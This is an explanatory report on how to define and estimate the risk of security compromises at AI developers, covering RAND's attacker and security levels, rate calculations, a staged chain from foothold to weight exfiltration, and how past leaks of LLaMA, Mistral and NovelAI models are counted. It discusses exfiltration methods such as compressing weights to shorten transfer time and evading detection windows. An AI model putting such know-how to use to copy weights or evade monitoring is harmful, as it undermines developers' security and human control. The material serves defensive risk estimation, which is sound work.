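# What counts as a compromise when estimating the risk to AI developers

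## What a compromise estimate is and what it has to fix

A compromise estimate is a stated probability or rate of a defined security event at an AI developer, for example a 5% chance each year that somebody steals the company's best model. These estimates matter because several developers have published policies that tie a model's protection to how dangerous the model is, and judging whether that protection is adequate requires some idea of how often it fails. An estimate has to define the event it covers, because "event" can mean anything from one stolen password to the loss of the most valuable file the company owns, and stolen passwords are much more common.

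### Model weights and why a copy is worth having

The most valuable file is usually the model. A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them little by little, and they then determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model without the developer.

A model's weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (four tokens make about three words). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would cover more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief also avoids having to collect training data and develop a training method. He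 still needs computers and the model's architecture, the design the weights fit into, though RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

A developer also loses control of a stolen copy, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The developer can monitor its customers' requests but not a copy running on someone else's machines, and a little further training removes the refusals it built in.

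Rodriguez suggested to Nevo that the next generation of models would soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo thought that how long a stolen model keeps its value depends on the thief's purpose. A country competing for economic advantage cares about the age of a model, although theft might still save it years. Someone who wants to do harm cares much less, since a model that can help with something terrible can still do so after newer models come out. The competitive motive looks somewhat weaker now than it did then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best closed models lead the best freely downloadable ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so a competitor willing to wait can get a comparable model free.

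The know-how behind a model's weights is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, distinguishes it from the weights themselves. Someone who steals a weight file has a working model immediately. A stolen training technique can improve every later model, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it, and someone can pass it on in a conversation. An estimate of the chance that someone "steals AI secrets" could be about either the weights or the know-how.

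### Who might try

RAND sorts possible thieves by the size of the operation they mount into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. It matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system that can probably withstand an operation of that size.

| Level | Kind of operation | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
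| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
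| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels describe operations, so one group can appear at more than one level. A skilled gang is running an OC2 operation when it sprays attacks at random and an OC3 operation when it spends months on a single target. Insiders sit at OC3 because RAND judged that robust defense against them costs about as much as defense against a syndicate, even though the measures only partly overlap. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a company spokesperson says OpenAI's attackers range from insiders and cybercriminals to nation-states, which is roughly OC3 upward.

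Some researchers and developers now use the scale. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) states a research goal of moving a system from SL3 to SL4 by lengthening the time that a covert copy takes from minutes or hours to days or years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which recommends level 2 for a model that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. That developer adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures, so two firms at "level 4" may have built different defenses. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve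 SL5.

An analyst can't read a rate of compromise off this scale. A rate requires both the number of attempts per year and the chance that each succeeds. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart an OC3 operation, but RAND attaches no number to "likely". The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also scores the feasibility of particular techniques, but those scores apply to a single operation against an average technology company, and RAND warns that many attempts make at least one success more likely. The levels describe how strong an attack is, not how often one arrives. RAND does give one frequency, that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but this is a capacity to attack targets of every kind,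 and nobody knows what share goes to AI developers.

### Rates and probabilities

A rate counts events per unit of exposure. The usual unit for this subject is the firm-year, which is one developer observed for one year. Ten developers observed for three years make 30 firm-years, and three events among them give a rate of 0.1 per firm-year. A probability is the chance that something happens at least once in a stated amount of exposure. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed 1. If a company loses control of an employee's account twice a year on average, the rate is 2 per firm-year, while the probability of at least one such loss in a given year is about 86%.

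The conversion comes from cutting the year into many short slices. With a rate of λ per firm-year and k slices, each slice carries a chance of about λ/k, so the chance of getting through the whole year without an event is (1 − λ/k)^k. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−λ). Every additional firm and every additional year multiplies in another factor of exp(−λ), which for n firms over T years gives exp(−λnT) as the chance that nothing happens. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

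P = 1 − exp(−λnT)

At a rate of 0.01 per firm-year, λnT is 0.01 for one firm in one year, and P is about 1%. For eight firms over five years, or 40 firm-years, λnT is 0.4 and P is about 33%. Both percentages come from the same rate, but a reader who saw 1% in one article and 33% in another could easily conclude that the authors disagreed about the danger by a factor of thirty.

Multiplying 1% by 40 gives 40%, which is a little too high. The 0.4 is the expected number of events, which exceeds the probability of at least one event because two or more can occur. The gap is tiny when λnT is small and grows quickly as λnT increases.

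The formula can also be solved for the rate, λ = −ln(1 − P)/(nT), but this requires knowing n and T. If the 33% had referred to a single firm in a single year, the rate would have been 0.4 per firm-year, forty times higher.

All of this assumes that the events are independent, meaning a theft at one company doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. Real intrusions violate this assumption because one campaign often hits several victims. But the companies don't have to be equally secure. If their rates differ, the formula can use the average as λ, though that average may not describe any one company.

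In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described a hypothetical company that lets 50 employees read the weights and whose chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. This is an effective argument for giving fewer people access, but it is incomplete as a compromise estimate because the 98% has no time period. If it means "will not steal the weights this year", the implied rate is about 1 leak per firm-year. If it means "will not steal them in ten years here", the rate is about 0.1, and the chance in any one year falls to roughly 10%. The calculation also treats the 50 people as independent and leaves out outside hackers.

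### The five things to fix

A period is one of five things that an estimate has to fix.

- The event is what has to happen, and it should be a countable event, one defined tightly enough that two analysts with the same evidence would count it alike.
- The population is the set of firms at risk, for instance the frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time.
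- The unit of exposure is whatever the analyst divides the count by, whether firm-years, campaigns or attempts.
- The period is the stretch of calendar time that the figure covers.
- The evidence standard is what an analyst must know before counting an event: that it occurred, that someone detected it, that someone disclosed it, or that someone attributed it to a particular actor.

The estimate "0.01 thefts of a full set of weights per firm-year, at eight named frontier developers, from 2027 to 2031, including thefts that nobody notices" includes all five, though an analyst would still have to define what counts as a theft. Without the last phrase, a reader may well assume that the figure covers only thefts that reach the news, which could be far fewer. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never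 become public.

Ordinary language is least precise about the event. For example, somebody might read the sentence "An AI developer was compromised" in October 2026.

The sentence might have meant that outsiders had gained a foothold by getting into an account or an internal system. In *AI #192*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had entered Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in third-party software. Or the sentence might have meant that criminals had taken customers' data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes such a theft at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, which lost billing details and the "secrets" that let people and programs log in. A more technical reader might have taken it to mean that intruders had reached the machines engineers use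 for development. This also happened at Fireworks later the same month, when attackers came in through a cloud provider and ran their own workload on the company's development machines.

A fourth reader might have thought of spying by an employee. The Indian Express reports that federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer that October and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, which prosecutors still had to prove. Such a recorder can reveal plans without anyone breaking into a computer. A fifth reader, probably one who worries about AI risk, would have assumed weight exfiltration, meaning that an unauthorized copy of the model's weights had reached a system the developer does not control. None of these accounts mentions such a copy, and published counts of earlier cases conflict.

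An analyst who accepts all five meanings finds four incidents at three companies in these accounts. If the analyst excludes Fireworks because it supplies infrastructure and is not a frontier developer, the count falls to two. An analyst who counts only stolen weights finds none.

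## Foothold, research-network access, weight access and exfiltration

An intruder can get into an AI company's systems and still have no access to its models. An outsider who wants the weights normally has to take over an account or machine, get from there to the systems that hold models, gain the ability to read the weights, and then move a copy out. An estimate for one step is little help in estimating another unless the analyst knows how often intruders get from one step to the next.

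### A test for each event

A foothold is unauthorized control of any of the developer's accounts, devices or systems, including accounts it rents from cloud and software companies. An outsider has a foothold if he has logged in, or if his program has run on the developer's equipment and contacted him. A phishing email that an employee opens and deletes does not count, nor does a stolen password if a second login check keeps the thief out. A backdoor that has contacted its owner counts even if he never uses it, because he could have sent it a command at any time.

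Some criminals specialize in gaining footholds, which they then hand over to other groups. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual report on break-ins investigated by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, found that the median time between one group's entry and the handover to a second group was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. A foothold that is handed over still counts as one foothold, because the developer lost control of the machine once.

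Research-network access is unauthorized access to the systems on which the developer builds, trains or stores models. An intruder has it once he opens a session or runs a command on one of them. Finding the training cluster on a network diagram isn't enough. The servers that answer customers' requests also count, because they must hold the weights to produce an answer. RAND points out that customers expect constant online access to these models, which limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that run them.

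Weight access is the unauthorized ability to read or use the weights where the developer keeps them, without copying them out. An intruder has it if a request from their account to open the weight files or load the model would have succeeded. Investigators can often determine this from the account's permissions, even if the intruder never made the request. Access to the research network doesn't guarantee weight access. Most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted reading of the whole weight file, according to RAND, so a developer can give its staff an interface that runs the model but resists copying. A stolen customer key doesn't count as weight access, because it only lets the thief send requests under the same monitoring and limits as other customers. An intruder who runs the model from inside can avoid both.

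Weight exfiltration happens only when an unauthorized copy of the weights reaches a system that the developer does not control. A transfer that the developer cuts off halfway does not count, nor does a copy that the intruder leaves in a hidden folder on the developer's own cluster. Anyone estimating the risk also has to specify how much of the copy must arrive, and in what condition.

On an outsider's usual path, each of these events requires the one before it. To copy the weights, an attacker must be able to read them, which requires reaching a system that holds them, which in turn requires controlling something that belongs to the developer. Every exfiltration therefore also counts as weight access, every instance of weight access as research-network access, and every instance of research-network access as a foothold. The rates can stay level or fall from one stage to the next, but they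 can't rise, so an estimate in which outsiders steal weights more often than they gain footholds contains a mistake.

### Multiplying along the chain

The nesting gives a simple way to get from a common event to a rare one:

exfiltration rate = foothold rate × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

q₁ is the chance that a foothold leads to research-network access, q₂ the chance that research-network access leads to weight access, and q₃ the chance that weight access leads to exfiltration. If each of the k short slices of the year has a λ/k chance of containing a foothold, each has a q₁λ/k chance of containing one that leads to research-network access. Such footholds therefore occur at a rate of q₁λ per year.

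Suppose a developer suffers 0.5 footholds a year, and the three chances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The last column covers eight such firms over five years, or 40 firm-years.

| Event | Chance of getting here from the stage before | Rate per firm-year | Chance of at least one, one firm, one year | Chance of at least one, 40 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
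| Foothold | (start) | 0.5 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| Research-network access | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 98% |
| Weight access | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3% | 70% |
| Weight exfiltration | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 30% |

This firm's chance of a compromise this year is 39% if a foothold counts as one, but 0.9% if only theft of its weights does. On average, it would take two years for an attacker to gain a foothold and 111 years for one to steal the weights.

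Adding up the column of rates would count some intrusions more than once, because an intrusion that ends in exfiltration appears in every row. Sorting the footholds by where the intruder stopped gives categories that can be added. Of the 0.5 footholds a year, 0.4 go no further, 0.07 end on the research network, 0.021 end with weight access and 0.009 end in exfiltration.

Analysts should also multiply rates rather than yearly probabilities, and convert the result to a probability at the end. Taking 20% of 39% gives 7.9%, but the chance of research-network access is 9.5%. The 39% is the chance of at least one foothold in a year, so it doesn't account for the extra opportunities when the firm suffers several.

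The hardest part of estimating these probabilities is that each applies only to intruders who have reached the preceding stage. Suppose that opportunists hold 80% of footholds and reach the research network 10% of the time, while skilled groups hold the other 20% and reach it 60% of the time. The average is 0.2, as in the table, but skilled groups make up 60% of the intruders on the research network. If opportunists get from there to the weights 15% of the time and skilled groups 40% of the time, q₂ should be 0.3. An expert who averaged over everyone with a foothold would say 0.2, because 80% of that group are opportunists. Repeated over several stages, this mistake can lead to a large underestimate of the chance of theft.

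In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) build a chain of this kind for a criminal group attacking a large American company. The chain starts with the number of groups that would try and the number of attempts each would make in a year. The next three links are the probabilities of getting in through a deceptive email, creating and installing malware, and achieving the group's objectives, each conditional on the steps before it. The last link is the financial damage. An analyst can change one link and see how the final estimate changes. Professional forecasters had put the malware step at 25%, and the experts in the study raised it to between 30% and 35% for a group helped by the AI models of the time. With every other link fixed, going from 25% to 35% raises the rate of successful attacks by 40%.

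These are opinions, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misinterpreted the question. Their final step also covers moving through the network, collecting data and getting it out. That is too coarse for estimating the risk of weight theft, because a developer may defend those stages with quite different measures.

Errors also multiply along a chain. If each of the three chances in the table could be twice as high or half as high, the exfiltration rate could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.07 per firm-year. That range is wide given fairly modest doubts about each step, so measured values would help a great deal.

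### How far intruders get in other industries

The most famous measured drop from possible footholds to actual hacks comes from SolarWinds, an American software company. Hackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, its network-monitoring product, which the company then distributed to customers. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that, in a December filing with the American securities regulator, SolarWinds said about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion and fewer than 18,000 might have installed a version containing the backdoor. SolarWinds later estimated in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the attackers had actually hacked fewer than 100 customers, and said that media reports had mistaken the 18,000 figure for the number hacked.

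Other sources give somewhat different totals. According to SecurityWeek, early reports spoke of more than 250 breached organizations. *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, a conversation with the company's chief executive at the American think tank CSIS, cites a White House official's count of about 100 private-sector entities and nine federal agencies. That is about 0.6% of the 18,000, and the early count of 250 is 1.4%.

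Neither percentage is exactly the share of footholds that the attackers used. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* explains that many customers downloaded the update without installing it, and that others installed it on networks with no outside connection, where the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers. Those customers don't count as footholds, so the number of footholds was lower than 18,000, by an unknown amount, and the attackers used a correspondingly higher share of them.

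A bigger problem is that the attackers chose which victims to pursue. According to SecurityWeek, they delivered further malware only to organizations they had specifically targeted. The chance that an intruder passes a stage is the chance that he tries to go on, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he tries. The SolarWinds case is mostly evidence about the first. Thousands of companies had the backdoor installed but were safe because the attackers weren't interested in them. An AI developer can't count on that, because its main asset is one of the most sought-after files in the world. It would most like to know how often the attackers tried to go further and failed, and the case doesn't show this.

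The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, an American telecommunications company, draws on far more cases. It pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins, and covers November 2024 to October 2025. The report defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorized party. It contains more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 (about 71%) were breaches.

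The 71% share of incidents with confirmed data disclosure doesn't measure how often intruders get away with data. The incidents include 5,514 denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops working and usually don't require the attacker to get in. Only three of these involved confirmed disclosure, and excluding them all raises the share to about 86%. Some of the remaining breaches also start without a foothold, because an official who sends a file to the wrong person causes a breach with no intruder.

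The share also depends heavily on how records reach Verizon. The company gathers cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns, and these cases often became public because data was stolen. Its quality rules normally exclude incidents with too few recorded details but make an exception for confirmed breaches, which pushes the share up further. Counts in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) show that breaches make up 34% of incidents in finance, 65% in the information sector, 96% in education and 99% at small and medium-sized businesses. Intruders are unlikely to be almost three times as good at stealing data from small firms as from banks, so the sectors probably differ in which cases get recorded.

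One part of the Verizon report does cover movement between stages, using attack graphs, which map the accounts and machines an intruder could take over from each starting point. In 16% of the organizations mapped, an attacker with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of compromising a key administrator account or piece of infrastructure. If an AI developer resembled those organizations, and its administrators could reach the research network, the illustrative q₁ of 0.2 would be far too low. However, these figures come from maps of permissions, and a real intruder might miss a route or set off an alarm.

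The full edition of Mandiant's yearly report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), found evidence of data theft in 40% of the intrusions its staff investigated in 2025, up from 37% the year before. This figure is closer than Verizon's to measuring the drop between stages, because the cases are targeted attacks and aren't dominated by denial of service. But companies call in Mandiant when they think something serious has happened. A foothold that an IT department notices and closes the same afternoon probably never becomes a Mandiant case, so the share of all footholds that lead to data theft should be lower than 40%. However, the figure may also undercount thefts among Mandiant's own cases, because missing logs can leave a theft without evidence.

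In many of Mandiant's cases, the stolen data included passwords and information about the network that would help the intruders stay in, move around and gain higher privileges. Mandiant would count an intruder who stole such data from an AI developer as a data thief, even if he had not yet reached the research network.

None of these ratios concerns model weights, and using them as the combined chance of passing every stage after the foothold gives very different estimates. With 0.5 footholds per firm-year, the SolarWinds ratio would give 0.003 thefts per firm-year, the Mandiant ratio 0.2 and the Verizon ratio about 0.35, which is more than a hundred times the SolarWinds figure.

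### Moving terabytes out

Model weights are much larger than most stolen data, such as a list of passwords or a description of a training method. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of frontier models reached terabytes (a terabyte is a million megabytes), and argued that this makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, allows 1 kilobyte a month for stealing a developer's research secrets and 2 terabytes a month for stealing its weights. The second figure is two billion times the first, though Dean describes the difference as around a million times.

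The time that a copy takes is easy to write down:

time = size ÷ (compression factor × usable bandwidth)

Usable bandwidth is the speed at which an intruder can send data out without being stopped. Two terabytes a month is about 0.8 megabytes a second, which many home internet connections can manage. The weights' size is therefore weak protection unless the developer restricts what data may leave the building. Dean sees limits on high-bandwidth connections out of datacenters as the main challenge in protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders.

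Attackers can exfiltrate a model's weights faster if they compress them first. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, argues that attackers could shrink a model by a factor of up to 16 with minimal trade-offs, which would cut the time needed from months to days. If a model stores each weight in 16 bits, that leaves an average of one bit per weight. Brown and Mazeika achieve this by designing the compression for theft. Unlike a model compressed for everyday use, the stolen copy doesn't need to run well until it is decompressed, and a thief can presumably take his time doing that. The factor of 16 applies to the methods and models of 2024, so an estimate about a current model would need a newer figure.

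Later work has treated slowing the transfer as a defense, and one research goal is to make a covert copy take days or years. Dean defines each security level by whether it has a 95% probability of preventing a theft from being completed within two months, so a copy that takes three months wouldn't count against it.

Whether a slow copy succeeds depends on how long the intruder goes unnoticed. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time between an intruder's arrival and detection was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Suppose a developer's controls hold an intruder to 0.5 megabytes a second, an invented figure. Copying two terabytes would then take 46 days. About 38% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated lasted more than 30 days, so at most 38% would have left enough time. With 16-fold compression, the same copy would take about three days, and about 58% of the intrusions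 lasted more than a week.

In the chain, this would raise q₃ from at most 0.38 to at least 0.58 if detection were the only obstacle and the intruder could start copying on the day he arrived. In practice, he first has to find the weights, and a steady stream of data or the heavy computing that compression requires might give him away sooner. But the example shows that the rate of weight theft can rise by half or more without footholds becoming more common, so someone who tracked only the number of break-ins would miss the increase.

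The other special obstacle is separate storage, which affects q₂. If a developer keeps its weights behind an interface that resists copying, an intruder can spend months on the research network without being able to read them. Dean assumed, however, that around 1,000 employees at leading developers could interact with the weights in their daily research. At a company like that, an intruder who takes over a researcher's account may get research-network access and weight access at once, and q₂ is close to 1.

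### Paths that skip a stage

A critic could object that the chain describes only one kind of thief. An employee who works with the weights every day doesn't need a foothold. A supplier's technician, or someone who has broken into the supplier, may start inside the research network, as did the attackers who reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider. If such cases are common, multiplying the rate of footholds by three probabilities will underestimate the rate of theft.

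The objection is right about the single chain, but it doesn't rule out the method. An analyst can give each path its own starting rate and its own remaining stages, and then add up the results:

total exfiltration rate = sum over paths of (starting rate × chances of passing the remaining stages)

The next table adds two paths to the earlier example. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Path | Starting rate per firm-year | Stages still to pass | Exfiltrations per firm-year |
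|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.5 footholds | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.009 |
| Supplier | 0.02 entries straight into the research network | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.0018 |
| Insider | 0.01 employees who try to take weights they may already read | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.0158 |

Adding the two extra paths raises the yearly chance of a theft from 0.9%, for the outsider's path alone, to about 1.6%. The extra paths start 17 times less often than the outsider's path but account for 43% of thefts, because they skip the stages where most outsiders fail. If better login security halved the number of footholds outsiders gain, total thefts would fall by 28%, compared with the 50% suggested by the outsider's path alone.

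The four events stay nested when an intruder comes in through a supplier. He gains control of a machine on the research network, so the foothold and the research-network access happen at the same moment. An insider's theft includes neither event, because he uses his own account to open files he is allowed to open, on systems he is allowed to use. His first unauthorized act may be the exfiltration itself. At a company that was very good at keeping outsiders away, weight thefts could therefore in principle outnumber footholds. The rule that rates never rise along the chain is reliable only if the analyst excludes insiders.

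Figures from other industries give a rough idea of how common these paths are. Among the 2025 intrusions where Mandiant could identify the way in, it traced 6% to insiders and 5% to the compromise of a third party. In one case, suspected spies broke into an online software provider and used that access to break into the systems of customers in the American legal and government sectors. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, a much higher figure partly because Mandiant counts only cases in which another organization's accounts or systems were the way in. Both companies count intrusions of every kind. Insiders and third parties could account for a much larger share of weight thefts, for the same reason that the two rare paths in the table produce so many of the thefts.

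The sum works only if each theft belongs to exactly one path. Mandiant describes criminals who bribed contractors to hand over their corporate passwords, which involves both an insider and an outsider. If the analyst classifies thefts by their first unauthorized event, a theft carried out this way belongs to the outsider's path, because someone logged in to an account they weren't entitled to use.

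Most of the insiders Mandiant reported are harder to classify, because they were North Korean IT workers hired under false or stolen identities. The company issued the account to the person who used it but was wrong about who that person was. Treating these workers as outsiders would mean counting a foothold on the day they were hired, while treating them as insiders would mean counting nothing until they exceeded their permissions. The insider classification fits the chain better, because they start with the access their job provides and don't have to break in. But the estimate has to state the choice, since it changes the foothold count at any company that has hired one of them.

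Bandwidth matters less on the insider's path too. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive, and a limit on outgoing traffic doesn't stop an employee who can plug one in and carry it home. The q₃ for insiders therefore depends on controls such as locked ports and searches at the door, and an analyst can't take it from the outsider's chain.

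## What counts as theft of model weights

An employee who takes a closed model home on a drive and sells it has clearly stolen it. Other ways weights can get out are harder to classify, and the published counts differ on them. In 2024, RAND reported at least one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

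A running total can't fall from one or two to zero, because a leak of weights can't be undone. Unless one of the sources is wrong, they must be counting different things.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

RAND's two cases are models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* explains that Meta decided case by case which researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could have it, under a license for noncommercial research. On March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests, a copy appeared on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. It was shared as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another without a central server. Anyone could then download the model and tamper with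 it, as Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) noted.

Meta tried to have copies removed. In a request to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it called one copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". That copy went offline, but once people have stored a model on their own machines, takedowns only make it harder to find.

None of these accounts identifies the person who uploaded LLaMA. Meta said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". An approved researcher may have passed on a copy, or someone may have lied on an application, and neither would have had to break into Meta's systems.

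The Mistral leak came in late January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blames an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The files were a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2, a later Meta model. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand a takedown.

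RAND doesn't explain its "arguably", but it probably used the word because it was unsure whether the Mistral model was among the most capable of its time. Mensch called the model old, but The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes early user tests in which it mostly matched or beat Mistral's best openly available model, and one benchmark on which it beat every language model except GPT-4.

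Bengio and colleagues write that closed weights can become accessible "through theft or leakage", but they count only thefts, and their count is zero. This is probably because nobody reported an intruder in Meta's or Mistral's systems. They don't define theft, but a natural reading is that someone takes weights that the developer was keeping to itself, and Meta and Mistral had already given theirs to outsiders. RAND counts models that got out permanently, by any route.

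### The NovelAI breach

An earlier case fits the word "theft" better. The American company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a paid service that generates stories and anime pictures. NovelAI suffered a data breach on October 6, 2022, three days after launching its image generator. In a takedown notice to GitHub that November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. Anlatan said the user had no permission to access the private repository that held the original code, and it listed more than 20 copies of the user's own repository.

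This looks like a publicly documented theft of a closed model, so it is odd that Bengio and colleagues count none. They may have left it out because they cover general-purpose AI, and a model that draws anime has a fairly narrow purpose. They may also not have regarded the notice as confirmation, since it mentions a "model" but not weights and doesn't describe the break-in. RAND would exclude the case because NovelAI had adapted its image model from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, and the result was not a frontier model.

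The next table applies four definitions to the three cases, assuming that the NovelAI files included weights.

| What the analyst counts | LLaMA | Mistral | NovelAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that reaches the public without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| The same, but only for the most capable models of their time | Yes | Arguably | No | 1 or 2 |
| Weights that an intruder takes from the developer | No | No | Yes | 1 |
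| The same, but only for the most capable models of their time | No | No | No | 0 |

Two analysts could each report one theft of model weights but mean different cases, because one counts only LLaMA and the other counts only NovelAI.

The first two definitions require the model to reach the public. A government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep it secret, so these definitions could miss the theft. To include it, an analyst has to count the first unauthorized copy, wherever it goes.

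### Who held the weights

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both count as weight exfiltration, because neither company had agreed to the posting or controlled the computers that received the files. But the chain from foothold to exfiltration doesn't describe either leak, because in each case the leaker probably already had the weights on his own machine.

An analyst should record who held the weights just before the unauthorized copy. If the developer held them, including on machines it rents, the copy is a breach of the developer's own security. If a researcher or customer held them, it is a leak by a recipient. The harm can be identical, so both belong in a count of models that developers have lost control of. The two should have separate rates, because a developer that gives its weights to nobody can't suffer a leak by a recipient.

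An applicant who obtains weights by lying on a form is a borderline case. It makes more sense to treat him as a recipient than as a thief, because the developer sent him the file willingly and better vetting would have stopped him. This is consistent with counting North Korean IT workers hired under false names as insiders, as we did earlier.

When an employee takes a copy of the weights, it counts as a theft from the developer by the insider path. The case is harder when an engineer breaks the rules by putting the weights on her own laptop so she can work over the weekend. She means no harm and may cause none, but the definition includes her copy because it is unauthorized and on a device her employer doesn't control. Requiring bad intent would exclude her, but analysts would then have to judge motives from outside the company and could easily disagree. It is easier to count the copy and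 note whether it went any further. If she had used a company laptop, the weights would have stayed under the company's control unless she quit and kept the laptop.

### Incomplete copies and old models

The Mistral leak shows that a thief doesn't need an exact copy. The leaked file was quantized, which means it stored each weight less precisely to save space, but the model still came close to the best models on some tests. A definition that required an exact copy would exclude this leak, along with any theft in which the intruder compressed the weights to get them out faster.

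A copy can also be usable even if parts are missing. NovelAI later published the weights of only two components of its oldest anime model, and told users to take any others they needed from the public release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A thief who had stolen just those two components could have got the rest there too. A missing part therefore matters only if the thief can't get it elsewhere.

Checkpoints, the snapshots of a model that developers save during training, raise a similar problem. A thief who takes one has a complete file of an unfinished model. One way to decide whether to count it is to compare two costs:

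r = cost of finishing the model ÷ cost of training it from scratch

A stolen copy then counts if r, the share of the training cost left to spend, is below a stated threshold, such as 10%. Suppose that training costs $78 million, RAND's figure for GPT-4, and that the cost is spread evenly over training. A checkpoint from 95% of the way through leaves $3.9 million to spend, so r is 5% and the theft counts. A checkpoint from 30% of the way through leaves about $55 million, so r is 70% and the theft doesn't count. To finish training, the thief would also need the training data and the method.

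A stated threshold gives analysts the same rule to apply, though the 10% is arbitrary and outsiders will often have to guess r. Thefts of early checkpoints belong on a separate list, because an intruder who took one could probably have taken the finished model by waiting a few weeks.

"Most capable" doesn't specify a date, so it is unclear whether old models count. RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. By that definition, GPT-4 would still be a frontier model if someone stole it in 2030. An analyst assessing danger should instead judge the model by the date of the theft. The best downloadable models are less than a year behind the most advanced ones on benchmarks, so a stolen three-year-old model might be no better than one the thief could download for free. The same applies to a small model that the developer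 sells cheaply.

Such thefts should have their own count because they still matter for assessing security, especially if the developer keeps its old and new models on the same servers. A copy of weights that the developer has already published shouldn't count, and RAND excludes such models because securing particular copies no longer has any value. A theft still counts if the weights are published afterward, as may have happened at NovelAI, because the thief took weights that weren't publicly available at the time.

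### Using a model without taking it

An intruder who has access to the weights and runs the model on the developer's own machines gets part of what a thief gets. But he can use only as much computing power as goes unnoticed, and he loses the model when the developer removes his access. These limits are a good reason to count weight access separately from exfiltration, even when the intruder does something alarming with that access.

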